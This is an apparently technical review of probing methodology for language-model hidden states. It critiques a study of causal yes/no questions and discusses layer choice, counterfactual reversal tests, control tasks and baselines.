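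A second experiment gave the opposite result. Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, and let the model reason at length. This probe was more powerful and could use the states of all earlier tokens. Across 467 questions, its accuracy at layer 22 exceeded the baseline by 0.230 for the next option letter and by 0.628 for the final answer. Even before the model had referred to any option, the probe could recover the final answer with an accuracy 0.402 above the baseline.

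The cause of the reversal is unknown because the model, task, token positions and probe all changed at once. An exploratory run with Qwen3.5-4B on MMLU also favoured the final answer, at layer 19, which suggests that the change of model didn't cause the reversal. Running the puzzles under the second procedure failed because some of the next-name probes did not learn even their training data. Han and colleagues rightly report this as a missing result, not as evidence that the information is absent.

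The next word is unlikely to explain Ding and Zhang's result. They take the hidden state at the end of the prompt, where the next word is the spoken Yes or No. A probe that had picked up that word would match the spoken answer and so be right about half the time, but theirs is right at least 96.9% of the time.

The two studies also define "the answer" differently. Han and colleagues trained the MMLU probes to predict the model's final choice. On the 102 questions that Qwen3-8B got wrong, the probe predicted the model's choice 79.8% of the time and the correct option 11.5% of the time. Ding and Zhang trained their probes on the correct answer, so recovering it is not evidence that the model has chosen it.

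### Choosing the layer

A model has dozens of layers to probe, and researchers usually report the best. If they choose it by its score on the test questions, the reported score is too high, because the highest of several noisy measurements tends to be an overestimate. Suppose eight layers are equally good and a researcher tests each on 160 independent prompts. The standard error of an accuracy p is √(p(1 − p)/160), or 0.040 at p = 0.5 and 0.011 at p = 0.98. The best of the eight scores is then about 0.06 too high at p = 0.5 and less than 0.02 too high at p = 0.98. In practice the layers' errors are correlated, which makes the inflation smaller.

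The measured difference between the peak layer and a layer chosen on separate data varies by field. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) found a difference of 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. For models of brain recordings, *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) found an average difference of 0.034 and a maximum of 0.191. In 9 of its 36 cases, an intermediate layer seemed to beat the output when the researchers chose the layer on test data, but did worse than the output when they chose it on validation data.

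Ding and Zhang's two accounts of how they chose their layer, described above, differ on whether the anti-commonsense test questions influenced the choice. The table below compares their main result with a separate check, which includes scores at the two layers they fixed in advance.

| Model | Main result (layer) | Best in the check (layer) | Layer 8 | Layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.969 (16) | 0.988 (12) | 0.975 | 0.988 |
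| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.994 (16) | 1.000 (16) | 0.975 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.988 (28) | 1.000 (16) | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.994 (8) | 0.994 (8) | 0.994 | 0.994 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.994 (28) | 1.000 (16) | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.994 (32) | 1.000 (8) | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.000 (32) | 1.000 (32) | 0.994 | 0.994 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.981 (16) | 1.000 (8) | 1.000 | 1.000 |
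| DeepSeek-7B | 0.975 (16) | 0.981 (16) | 0.919 | 0.981 |

Even the lowest fixed-layer score, DeepSeek-7B's 0.919, is 0.444 above the model's spoken accuracy, so the choice of layer can't have created the main result. The table doesn't show which account of the selection is true. Some models score differently at the same layer in the two sets of results, such as Mistral-7B with 0.981 and 1.000 at layer 16, so the sets must come from different procedures. For seven of the nine models, the main result is lower than the best score in the check, which at least shows that Ding and Zhang did not report the highest numbers they had.

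The choice of layer matters far more when a probe is tested on a benchmark it wasn't fitted on. Ding and Zhang fitted probes for Qwen2.5-7B on CLadder's commonsense questions and applied them unchanged to CounterBench, which uses invented words. One set of 160 prompts concerns direct causes ("adjacent"), and the other concerns indirect causes ("transitive").

| Test questions | Layer 4 | Layer 8 | Layer 12 | Layer 16 | Layer 20 | Layer 24 | Layer 28 |
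|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLadder, commonsense (cross-validated) | 0.988 | 0.975 | 0.981 | 0.994 | 0.981 | 0.981 | 0.950 |
| CounterBench, adjacent | 0.556 | 0.650 | 0.594 | 0.506 | 0.769 | 0.844 | 0.725 |
| CounterBench, transitive | 0.506 | 0.700 | 0.575 | 0.606 | 0.894 | 0.913 | 0.850 |

On CLadder, the probe scores nearly the same at every layer. Choosing a layer by those scores would select layer 16, where the probe is close to chance on CounterBench. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that they chose layer 24 after seeing the CounterBench scores. But the probe also does well at the neighbouring layers 20 and 28, so the result at layer 24 is probably not luck.

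They suggest that the earlier layers' signal depends on the particular story and that the later layers' signal is more abstract. The scores fit that explanation. After only four layers, a probe recovers 98.8% of the answers on CLadder, but almost none of its success carries over, as one would expect if it were reading copied features of the question. For Qwen2.5-7B, the main result of 0.994 comes from layer 8, where the CLadder probe reaches only 0.650 and 0.700 on CounterBench.

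## Second criterion: the readout reverses on a counterfactual

Counterfactual pairs exclude every cue that the two prompts share, such as the topic of the story, for a simple arithmetical reason. Write z(x) = w · h(x) + b for the probe's weighted sum on a prompt, and split the sums for a pair into a shared part s and an opposed part a:

z(x) = s + a and z(x′) = s − a, where s = (z(x) + z(x′)) / 2 and a = w · Δh / 2

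The term s includes the offset b and everything that the story, names and sentence structure contribute equally to both hidden states. The probe gives opposite answers only if a is larger than s in absolute value. In the invented smoking example, the sums 2.2 and −1.4 give s = 0.4 and a = 1.8, so the probe reverses. If the sums are 2.2 and 1.6, then s = 1.9 and a = 0.3, and the probe gives the same answer both times.

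In the failed case, the edit still moved the sum in the right direction, by 0.6. A failed reversal therefore doesn't show that the state lacks the answer, because the shared part may be too large. Merin's copied digit had this problem, since its signal was tiny compared with the variation between stories. A more lenient test would use only the sign of w · Δh, but that requires both prompts at once, and Ding and Zhang's definition requires a readout that gets each prompt right by itself.

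### The invariant-comparator bound

The same reasoning holds for readouts of any complexity. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, states it as the invariant-comparator bound: a decoder that receives only inputs that are identical across a pair is right on at most half of the prompts in balanced pairs. For yes/no questions the proof takes two lines. Let q be the probability that the decoder says Yes, given everything the two prompts share. It is right with probability q on the prompt whose answer is Yes and with probability 1 − q on the other, so its expected accuracy is

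(q + (1 − q)) / 2 = 1/2

With more than two possible answers, the accuracy can be lower because the decoder may pick an answer that is wrong for both prompts. Random choices don't help unless they carry information about which prompt of the pair the decoder received.

Sion needed the bound to find out whether a language model represents the path it decides against. Gemma-4-31B-it read descriptions of small networks of states and chose action A or B. Sion then tested whether a probe could identify a state on the path the model had not chosen. In the original design, the second step had only two possible states, one on each path, so a decoder could identify the unchosen state by finding the chosen one and ruling it out. Elimination was right on both prompts in 81.8% of pairs, compared with 68.8% for the probe meant to read the unchosen path directly.

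The new design put two possible continuations on the unchosen path. Swapping two labels in the rules changed which continuation led to a reward, while the model's choice and the list of candidates stayed the same. The probe compared the state just before the answer with "keys", the hidden states where the model read each candidate's name. The model read these names before the first changed word, so the keys had to be identical in each pair of original and swapped prompts. Sion confirmed this bit for bit in 1,000 pairs. A decoder given only the keys and the choice could therefore score at most 0.5.

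The full probe scored 0.521, with a 95% interval from 0.480 to 0.557, so the state before the answer added nothing detectable. The probe identified a state on the chosen path among twelve candidates with an accuracy of 0.886, so it wasn't too weak to read anything. The score for the unchosen path rose to 0.703 when the changed rules came before the keys, which allowed the keys to differ.

By this bound, a probe that relied only on the story, the names or the topic would score 0.5 over both prompts in Ding and Zhang's pairs. Their lowest score was 0.969, which rules out all such explanations.

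### A progress probe that ignored the instruction

High accuracy on ordinary test data does not guarantee that a probe will respond when the input is edited. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) studied π0.5, a model that controls a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. They distinguish weak decodability, where a linear probe works on data like its training data, from strong decodability, where the same probe also works after the inputs that the property depends on are edited. These conditions closely match recovery and reversal, except that the property can be a number.

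In their study, the number was task progress, defined as the share of time remaining, from 1 at the start to 0 on completion. A linear probe on the first layer of the model's language part predicted it with an R² of 0.95, so its predictions accounted for 95% of the variation. The researchers then kept the images and the arm's position but changed the noun in the instruction, for example from "put the pear onto the plate" to "put the apple onto the plate". The probe's output hardly changed, so it had probably learned to judge progress from the images alone.

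Bhardwaj and colleagues retrained the probe with swapped instructions, which they labelled 1.0, meaning no progress. Adding these examples alone didn't work, because the probe could fit a constant label by raising its overall output. They therefore trained on pairs of original and swapped instructions, and penalised the probe unless its output for the swapped one was higher by a set margin. A second loss term kept its predictions close to the progress labels.

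The new probe, at layer 10, stayed near 1.0 for swapped instructions and tracked progress for the original ones. But R² on ordinary data fell to 0.33. Bhardwaj and colleagues attribute the loss partly to the crude label, since true progress on a swapped task is hard to define, and partly to the choice of layer. Returning to the early layers didn't help, because probes trained this way at layers 0 to 4 neither responded to the noun nor tracked progress.

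The retrained probe shows that the middle layers carry information about the noun. But because this probe was trained on noun swaps, its response to them is weaker evidence of a general progress signal than the same response from the original probe would have been. A different edit, such as moving the objects, would be a better test.

The original probe's failure has another possible explanation. When the researchers let the model act on a swapped instruction, it reached for the original fruit in all ten episodes. The probe may have accurately described what the robot was going to do, even though it was wrong about the task in the instruction. A failed reversal can come from the probe or from the model, and the test alone doesn't show which.

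### Negated statements in earlier truth probes

In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues had already used negation in a similar way to train a truth probe without labels. They required the probe's probabilities for a statement and its negation to add up to one. They used reversal as a training objective rather than as a test, so a probe could also satisfy it by tracking another property that negation reverses, such as whether most people would agree with the statement.

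Later work tested probes on negated statements, and the probes often failed. Levinstein and Herrmann found in 2024 that existing true/false classifiers did not carry over to negated statements, as Poulis, Crovella and Terzi recount in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026). In the same year, Bürger and colleagues traced such failures to two directions in the hidden state: one that separates true from false statements whether they are affirmative or negated, and one that does so for affirmative statements but reverses for negated ones.

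Poulis and colleagues found that the balance between these directions depends on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" were almost perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, the same probes scored nearly every false statement above nearly every true one in layers 4 to 10. Probes from the middle layers classified both kinds correctly. A probe that detects whether a city and a country belong together would behave like the probes from layers 4 to 10, because "Paris is not in Australia" is true although the city and country don't match.

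*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposed that a probe's success with negation depends more on the language model than on the probe. Results in *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) support this. Laubrock trained probes on simple geographic statements and tested them on negated ones, before and after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example dialogues. Laubrock measured d′, roughly the distance in standard deviations between the probe's outputs for true and false statements, which is negative when false statements score higher. With fine-tuning, d′ rose from −1.28 to +0.69 in OLMo 2 and from −1.43 to +3.05 in Apertus.

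Even before fine-tuning, probes fitted directly to the negated statements separated them perfectly in both models. The information was already linearly decodable, but along a different direction from the one learned by the probe trained on simple statements.

### Cues that change along with the answer

The invariant-comparator bound covers only properties that stay the same within a pair. If another property changes in step with the answer in every pair, a readout of that property recovers every answer and reverses on every pair. Sion ran into this problem while building the paired networks. Label counts revealed which path continued, first at one step and then, after a correction, at the next. In an even earlier version of the task, the correct answer in all 300 pilot examples was the state with the smallest reward printed in the prompt.

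Changing "cause" to "prevent" changes a word that the answer depends on, but the pairs in Ding and Zhang's main experiment only swap cause and effect in the question. If the original question always names the cause first and its answer is always Yes, a probe can classify every prompt correctly from the order of the names.

In one of Ding and Zhang's follow-up tests on the same 80 items, the correct answer to "does c cause e?" is always Yes. But Yes is correct for only 47.5% of the spoken answers in the main experiment, so the two tests can't be using the same questions and labels. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the probe's label is confounded with question format. If that label records only the order of the names, while the spoken answers are scored against CLadder's own answers, the main gap between the probe and the spoken answers compares performance on two different tasks.

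Four invented prompts show how different edits would expose a probe that relies on word order. One such probe predicts Yes if the question names glim first, and a second predicts Yes if the evidence and the question name the two things in the same order.

| Evidence | Question | Correct answer | Order in the question | Same order in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glim affects prand. | Does glim cause prand? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
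| Glim affects prand. | Does prand cause glim? | No | No | No |
| Prand affects glim. | Does glim cause prand? | No | **Yes** | No |
| Prand is affected by glim. | Does glim cause prand? | Yes | Yes | **No** |

Bold marks the errors. The top two prompts form a pair like those in the main experiment, and both readouts pass it. The readout that uses only the question fails when the evidence is reversed instead of the question. The readout that compares the two orders handles this edit correctly, but it fails when a passive sentence names the effect first, which doesn't change the answer.

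The score of 0.988 after only four layers of Qwen2.5-7B is consistent with a shortcut of this kind, since a model could plausibly make the order of two names readable that early. A probe on the last token's input vector scores 0.500, as expected, because attention has not yet brought in information from the rest of the prompt. Poulis and colleagues' probes were also almost perfect at layer 4 but failed there on negated statements, and the truth of arithmetic equations became readable much later. The models and tasks differ, so this comparison is only a reason to suspect a shortcut.

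### The six hard-negative families

Ding and Zhang address the confound with a separate set of questions, and they write that their claim about the readout rests on this test rather than on the main probe alone. They needed the test because, in an earlier check on Qwen2.5-14B, the probe accepted "a causes b" for all 20 items in which a and b shared a common cause and for 55% of the items in which they were only correlated. They attribute these errors to the template, which didn't properly separate these cases from direct causation.

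They then wrote six families of 24 questions each. In every family the question is whether a directly causes b.

| Family | Information in the prompt | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | An equation links a to b, without causal words | Yes |
| Common cause | A third factor influences both | No |
| Correlation only | a and b occur together | No |
| Conflicting wording | The text uses the word "cause", but the evidence contradicts it | No |
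| Matched, direct | Observed probabilities, plus what happens after an intervention | Yes |
| Matched, common cause | The same observed probabilities, with a different result of the intervention | No |

In Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral-7B, the probe was right on all 144 questions, which rules out some simple shortcuts. A probe that relied on causal words would have failed on the direct family and the family with conflicting wording, and a probe that relied only on observed probabilities couldn't have separated the two matched families.

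But all the items in a family have the same correct answer. The researchers split the data by item, so the probe was trained on examples from all six families and could succeed by recognising a family's template.

The models' spoken answers were also right on all 144 questions. Both accuracies were therefore 1.000, which leaves no gap, although Ding and Zhang write that the gap "survives" this test. The probes read the last layers of the models (layer 48 of Qwen2.5-14B and layer 32 of Mistral-7B), so they may have found only the Yes or No that the model was about to output. That explanation was unlikely in the main experiment because many spoken answers there were wrong, but this test, which deals with word order, leaves it open.

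Leaving whole families out of the training data is a better check. The probe scored 1.000 on the common-cause, correlation-only and conflicting-wording families after training on the other three. However, the correct answer is No in all three test families, so a probe that outputs No for anything unfamiliar would also score 1.000.

When the researchers left both matched families out of the probe's training data, its accuracy on the direct family fell to 0.083 (2 of 24), while the model's stated answers were all still correct. The only remaining training family with the answer Yes was the one with equations, and the probe seems to have learned the features of that family instead of direct causation. The matched families come closest to counterfactual pairs, in which the question stays fixed and the evidence changes. Because the probe outputs No on 22 of the 24 direct questions, it can reverse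 on at most two such pairs.

Ding and Zhang treat this as a limit of the probe rather than as evidence about the hidden state. They are right that the state contains the answer in linear form, because the output layer's weighted sum gives it correctly for all 24 questions. But their definition concerns what the fitted probe does, and here the fitted probe failed. A version with several phrasing templates reached 0.917 on held-out items in Qwen2.5-7B, but on correlation-only questions that gave the intervention first, the probe scored 0.167 and the model itself 0.375.

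### Better edits

A stronger test would also include edits that change a cue the probe might be relying on but leave the answer the same. The readout should not change under these edits. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) applied this idea to probes that separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. Grammatical sentences tend to be more probable, so such a probe might only be measuring probability. The experiment altered the sentences so that their probability would predict the wrong label.

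Accuracy fell by at most 3.19 percentage points in any model. Except in the smallest models, probes that were right on the original sentences were almost always right on the altered ones. A probe that measured only probability would have done much worse. An equivalent test for causal questions would use a passive sentence, or a story that mentions the effect before the cause.

Using several edits that reverse the answer also helps, because each has different side effects. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) lists many ways to reverse the answer to a single question. A researcher can replace "true" with "false" or "valid" with "invalid", change "does it follow" to "does it not follow", or negate the proposition itself. These edits need to be chosen carefully, because a question that begins "Is it not correct that" can make a model more likely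 to agree.

Combining two edits is even more informative. In the earlier example, 10% of the watered plants wilt and 70% of the others do, so the answer to whether watering makes wilting less likely is Yes. Swapping the two percentages changes the answer to No, and so does replacing "less" with "more". Making both changes restores Yes. A probe that only subtracts one percentage from the other reverses correctly when the percentages swap, fails to reverse when "less" becomes "more", and wrongly reverses when both change. A probe that passes all three comparisons must depend on a combination of the numbers and the question.

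Merin's operation swap extends this idea to values that a model might compute on the way to an answer. Ouro-1.4B solved word problems in two versions that differed only in one phrase: "gave her B more stickers", which requires the sum a + b, or "took B of her stickers", which requires the difference a − b. If the hidden state contains the required value, the sum should be easier to read in the first version and the difference in the second. If it contains only a general mixture of the two numbers, changing the phrase shouldn't affect which value is easier to read.

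| Version | Sum a + b | Difference a − b | Lead of the needed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.207 | 0.082 | 0.125 |
| Subtraction | 0.078 | 0.267 | 0.189 |

The scores are accuracies above the copy ceiling, and the average lead is 0.157. A fixed preference for sums can't produce this average, because it would raise one lead and lower the other by the same amount. But simulated states that contained only a general mixture reached an average lead of 0.14, so the 0.157 may not be clear evidence of a computed value.

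The test also missed a value that Qwen2.5-7B had certainly computed. Just before the model wrote the value down, the average lead was only 0.017. The probe could read even random functions of the two input numbers with an accuracy of 0.99 to 1.00, so the needed value could hardly score higher. Merin replaced accuracy with the share of the state's variation that each value explains, and this version detected the computed value in two new checks. In Ouro-1.4B, the average lead under the new measure was 63% of the needed value's own share, above a threshold of 30% set with simulated mixtures. The effect was small, since the needed value explained less than 1% of the remaining variation.

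Ding and Zhang's probe scores are just as close to the maximum. A probe for the order of the names might also score 0.99 on prompts as uniform as CLadder's. Only prompts in which the order doesn't predict the answer could show which of the two the original probe detects.

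## Third criterion: controls at chance

A probe's score is hard to interpret without knowing what the same procedure would score if the hidden state lacked the information. Control readouts provide that baseline. Ding and Zhang's definition requires two controls, the random directions and the subspace fitted on nonsense-word questions, to be at chance on both the recovery and the reversal test. Their study also includes a third control, a probe fitted to random labels. On the anti-commonsense questions, the random directions score 0.548 to 0.659 and the random-label probes average 0.639 to 0.692, both above 0.5. Whether this counts against the study depends on the score expected of each control, which is often not 0.5.

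### Shuffled labels

The simplest control keeps the hidden states and the probe but shuffles the correct answers among the training items. The probe can then learn only noise, so it should do no better than guessing on held-out items. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) used this control for an attention probe, which learns how to weight the states at different tokens. The probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's final answers to four-option questions with 87.98% accuracy, compared with 28.24% after training on random labels. A linear probe reached 31.85%, which is above the 25% expected from guessing but only 3.61 points above the control. The control exceeds 25% partly because each figure comes from the best layer, and picking the highest of many noisy scores raises even a control's score.

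Chance can also differ from one divided by the number of options. *Refit the Probe* (2026) calculated it for three artificial tasks in which an item's position in the sequence reveals a little about the answer. The baselines were 0.5000 for the parity of a string of bits, 0.2423 for nested brackets, and 0.1771 for combining permutations of three objects. There are six such permutations, so ignoring position would have put the last baseline at 0.167. The control probes were at chance, averaging within 0.003 of the calculated baselines, while the real probes scored at least 0.938.

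Shuffling the labels can't distinguish a probe that reads the answer from one that reads a shortcut, because it breaks the labels' link to both. A probe that reads the topic of the story or the order of two names does well on the real labels and badly on shuffled ones, just like a probe that reads the answer.

Shuffling labels within groups controls for any shortcut the researcher can name. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, copied hidden states from a model's written-out reasoning into a run in which the model had to answer immediately. They labelled each state by whether the resulting answer was correct. Earlier states led to correct answers more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position in the reasoning. They therefore shuffled the labels only among states at the same position,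 which kept each position's success rate unchanged.

The metric is AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen success a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. An uninformative probe has an AUROC of 0.5. The control reached 0.55 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.53 for Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 0.84 and 0.80 for the real probes. The control should be slightly above 0.5 here, because the excess measures what position alone contributes.

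### Random labels for each word

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a control for memorisation by the probe. Its probes assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. Most words nearly always have the same tag, so a probe could recognise the word and look up its tag without reading any grammar from the hidden state.

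The control task assigns each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stays the same in every sentence. "Cat" might always be tagged as an adverb and "the" as a verb. The random tags are drawn in the same proportions as the real ones. A probe can learn this task only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

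| Probe on the first layer of ELMo | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of only 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The first two probes are equally accurate on real tags, but the network with a hidden layer learns arbitrary tags almost as well as real ones. Its 97.3% accuracy on real tags is therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo, a language model widely used at the time. Restricting the probes lowered their accuracy on arbitrary tags and barely reduced it on real ones. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrict a probe, didn't reliably help.

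No probe in this table has a control at chance. Hewitt and Liang regarded the linear probe as selective even though it learned 71.2% of the random tags. They asked for a large gap between accuracy on the real tags and on the random ones, not for a control at chance. The control tests for only one shortcut, memorising a label for each word, so high selectivity is not enough to show that the representation encodes the property, although Barez and colleagues describe that as the usual interpretation.

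Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, raised a different objection. The control score is meant to measure the probe alone, on the assumption that the representation can't help with random labels. If that were true, the score would be the same whatever network the states came from. They compared trained GPT-2 with a copy with random weights, using two ordinary probes and a prompting method in which the model itself outputs the tag after a trainable prefix.

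| Readout | Network | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Trained | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 |
| Logistic regression | Random weights | 38.84 | 35.76 | 3.08 |
| Network with hidden layer | Trained | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 |
| Network with hidden layer | Random weights | 47.89 | 45.71 | 2.18 |
| Prompting | Trained | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 |
| Prompting | Random weights | 13.14 | 7.66 | 5.48 |

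On random tags, the three readouts scored 13, 24 and 67 percentage points lower with an untrained network than with the trained one. The control score therefore depends on how easily a readout can identify a word from the hidden states, and training makes this easier. Prompting has the lowest selectivity on the trained network, even though it learned the least from the untrained one. A control score above chance may mean that the probe is too powerful, or only that the items are easy to tell apart by their hidden states.

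### The memorisation ceiling

Hewitt and Liang also explain how high a control score can go. A probe that has memorised every random label is right whenever a test item's type also occurred in training, and it has to guess on the rest. If s is the share of test items with a familiar type and c is the accuracy of guessing, then

ceiling = s + (1 − s) · c

Suppose a test has 100 four-option questions, 60 of which reuse a story from the training set. If each story has one random label, a probe that memorises the labels perfectly would be expected to score 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.70. A control score of 0.68 would therefore show only that the probe can recognise stories, even though it is far above the chance level of 0.25. If the test reused no stories, memorisation could not raise the expected score above 0.25, and a score of 0.68 would indicate a serious problem.

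Some researchers avoid the issue by letting no type occur in both the training and test sets. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters in words, argues that control tasks are then unnecessary. This holds for memorisation, since s is zero and the ceiling equals chance. But a probe could still use cues that carry over to new words, such as word length in a counting task.

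Selectivity is also misleading in such cases. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) measured probe scores as R² on some tasks, with training and test sets that shared no types. The control's R² was negative, meaning its predictions were worse than always predicting the average, so subtracting it made selectivity higher than the real probe's score. On two other tasks, the length and depth of grammatical dependencies, selectivity was negative throughout training because word identity was easier to read than the true labels. Those negative values don't show that the states lack grammatical information.

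### The study's own control task

In the main text, Ding and Zhang describe their control as a probe trained on randomly shuffled labels. Their appendix shows that it is a control task in Hewitt and Liang's sense. Each combination of a cause and an effect, such as smoking and lung cancer, gets one random label, which both prompts of a counterfactual pair share. The control probe learns these labels on commonsense questions and then has to reproduce them on anti-commonsense questions. Ding and Zhang repeated this with 20 random assignments per model.

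| Model | Control task, mean | Control task, 95th percentile | Selectivity | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.685 | 0.764 | 0.302 | 0.571 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.639 | 0.726 | 0.361 | 0.574 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.664 | 0.763 | 0.336 | 0.597 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.680 | 0.738 | 0.314 | 0.548 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.683 | 0.757 | 0.317 | 0.659 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.692 | 0.775 | 0.308 | 0.573 |
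| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.669 | 0.769 | 0.331 | 0.586 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.685 | 0.776 | 0.315 | 0.597 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 0.660 | 0.746 | 0.321 | 0.565 |

The control means are well above 0.5, but the study's design explains this. Of 31 cause-effect combinations, 13 occur in both the training and the test questions. If the questions are spread evenly over the combinations, perfect memorisation gives

13/31 + 18/31 × 0.5 = 0.42 + 0.29 = 0.71

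The control means are 0.02 to 0.07 below this ceiling. These means imply that the control probes reproduced the random label on 83–96% of the prompts with a familiar combination. The 95th percentiles exceed 0.71 because guesses on the other 18 combinations are sometimes lucky. Ding and Zhang don't specify whether 31 is the number of combinations in both sets together. If it is, the ceiling would be higher. For example, it would be 0.80 with 22 combinations in each set and 13 in common.

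The control scores show that a probe can recognise stories and memorise their labels, but they do not suggest that the real probe relied on this. Scoring both probes only on unfamiliar combinations would make the comparison much easier to interpret, because the control's expected score on those combinations is 0.5.

A deeper problem is that the control measures how well a probe can memorise one label per story. That strategy would score exactly 0.5 on the real task, so the reversal test already excludes it.

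High selectivity is also no evidence that the probe ignores the question's format, the shortcut that matters most here. Suppose the hidden states contained only the story and the order in which the question names the two events, and that this order fixed the probe's label in every pair. The real probe would use the order and score 1.0. The control probe couldn't use the order, because both prompts in a pair share a control label, and would score at most 0.71 by memorising stories. Selectivity would then be at least 0.29, close to the 0.302 to 0.361 reported in the study.

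A version of Mehrafarin and Konstas's control that shuffles labels only among prompts with the same question format would detect such a probe. If the format determines the label, all prompts with the same format have the same label, so shuffling changes nothing. The control would then score as high as the real probe, and selectivity would be zero.

### Random directions

The random control tests whether almost any direction would work. That is clearly not the case for these nine models, since the highest random score is 0.659 and the lowest fitted-probe score is 0.969.

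It is less obvious why the random scores are above 0.5. Reversing the sign of every weight turns each Yes into a No, so if a direction scores 0.6, the opposite direction scores 0.4. Averaged over many random directions, accuracy should be 0.5. The published figures seem to be averages, because a score such as 0.571 can't come from a whole number of correct answers out of 80 or 160. The labels must therefore have been used somehow, perhaps to decide which end of each direction counts as Yes. Ding and Zhang don't explain this step. If they used the test labels for it, luck alone would raise the average to about 0.53 on 160 prompts, but if they used the training labels, any consistent excess over 0.5 is real signal.

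A random direction may score above chance because it picks up real signal. In a simplified model, the Yes and No states differ by a fixed vector, and everything else about the prompts adds random variation. A random direction picks up a little of both, and their ratio doesn't depend on how many numbers the state contains. If the difference between Yes and No accounts for a tenth as much variance as everything else, a typical random direction scores about 0.58. If it accounts for a hundredth, the score is 0.53. Requiring random directions to score 0.5 would therefore reject the states in which the answer is most prominent. It is better to require that the fitted probe score higher than all of many random directions, each oriented with training labels.

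A control with randomly drawn weights can't show what fitting contributes, because it involves almost no fitting. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) used two controls for experiments that alter hidden states, a random direction and a direction derived from a probe trained on shuffled labels. The shuffled-label direction is the closer match because it comes from the same procedure as the real one. Neither control can reveal a shortcut, since both would score low whether the real probe relied on the answer or on word order.

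### The subspace from nonsense items

The other control Ding and Zhang require is a sham fitted on questions with invented words. It guards against a procedure that finds impressive directions in any set of pairs, and it removes everyday knowledge. They expect the result to be uninformative.

A nonsense prompt such as "Glim affects prand" still states a causal direction, and reversing the question reverses the correct answer. If a model represents causal direction independently of the words, the differences between nonsense pairs should contain that representation, and the sham control would do well because the finding is genuine.

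In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe fitted on commonsense questions also worked on CounterBench's invented words at the later layers, which Ding and Zhang attribute to an abstract signal. If they are right, a probe fitted on invented words should also work on familiar ones, and a sham at chance would be evidence against such a signal. The definition therefore requires a result that conflicts with the study's preferred interpretation, at least at the later layers.

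Ding and Zhang report no readout accuracy for the sham on either the recovery or the reversal test. They use the sham only in experiments that change the hidden state. In one of these, removing it had a much larger effect than removing a random direction. The third criterion is therefore untested for the sham, and the other control scores somewhat above 0.5.

A sham control with less information about the answer would use pairs of prompts that differ by an edit that doesn't change the answer. For example, one prompt could name the cause first in an active sentence, and the other could name the effect first in a passive one. The same procedure, applied to the differences between these prompts, would yield directions for changes of wording, which should perform at chance on the causal questions.

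### Text-only baselines

A text-only baseline predicts the answer from the prompt's words, without a language model. If it does as well as the probe, the probe's success may not require anything the model computed. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) tests for moral content by requiring probes on hidden states to beat a classifier based on TF-IDF by at least 10 percentage points. TF-IDF represents a text by how often each word occurs in it, giving more weight to words that are rare in other texts.

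A baseline that only counts words would be useless for Ding and Zhang's main pairs. "Does smoking cause cancer?" and "Does cancer cause smoking?" contain the same words, so the baseline would give both the same answer and score exactly 0.5. The probe would beat it easily even if it only detected which event the question names first. The baseline needs access to the cues a sceptic would suspect the probe of using, such as the order of the names in the evidence and in the question. Clarke and colleagues' random forest shows how strong a well-chosen baseline can be on CLadder.

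Ding and Zhang report no text-only classifier. The closest they come is the probe on the last token's input vector. That vector represents only one token, so the probe's chance-level score doesn't show how well a classifier could do with the whole text.

### Untrained networks

A network with random weights has the same architecture as the trained model and processes the same prompts, but it has learned nothing. This makes it a stricter baseline than guessing. In the 2022 comparison above, logistic regression on untrained GPT-2 identified 38.84% of real tags, while always choosing the most common tag would have given 12.58%. Each word still has its own input vector, and much of that vector remains after the random layers.

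*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) found the same effect when it looked for meaningful features among individual entries of hidden states. Untrained versions of three models scored 0.603 to 0.679, compared with 0.763 to 0.844 for the trained ones. The paper attributes the excess over 0.5 to similarities between input vectors.

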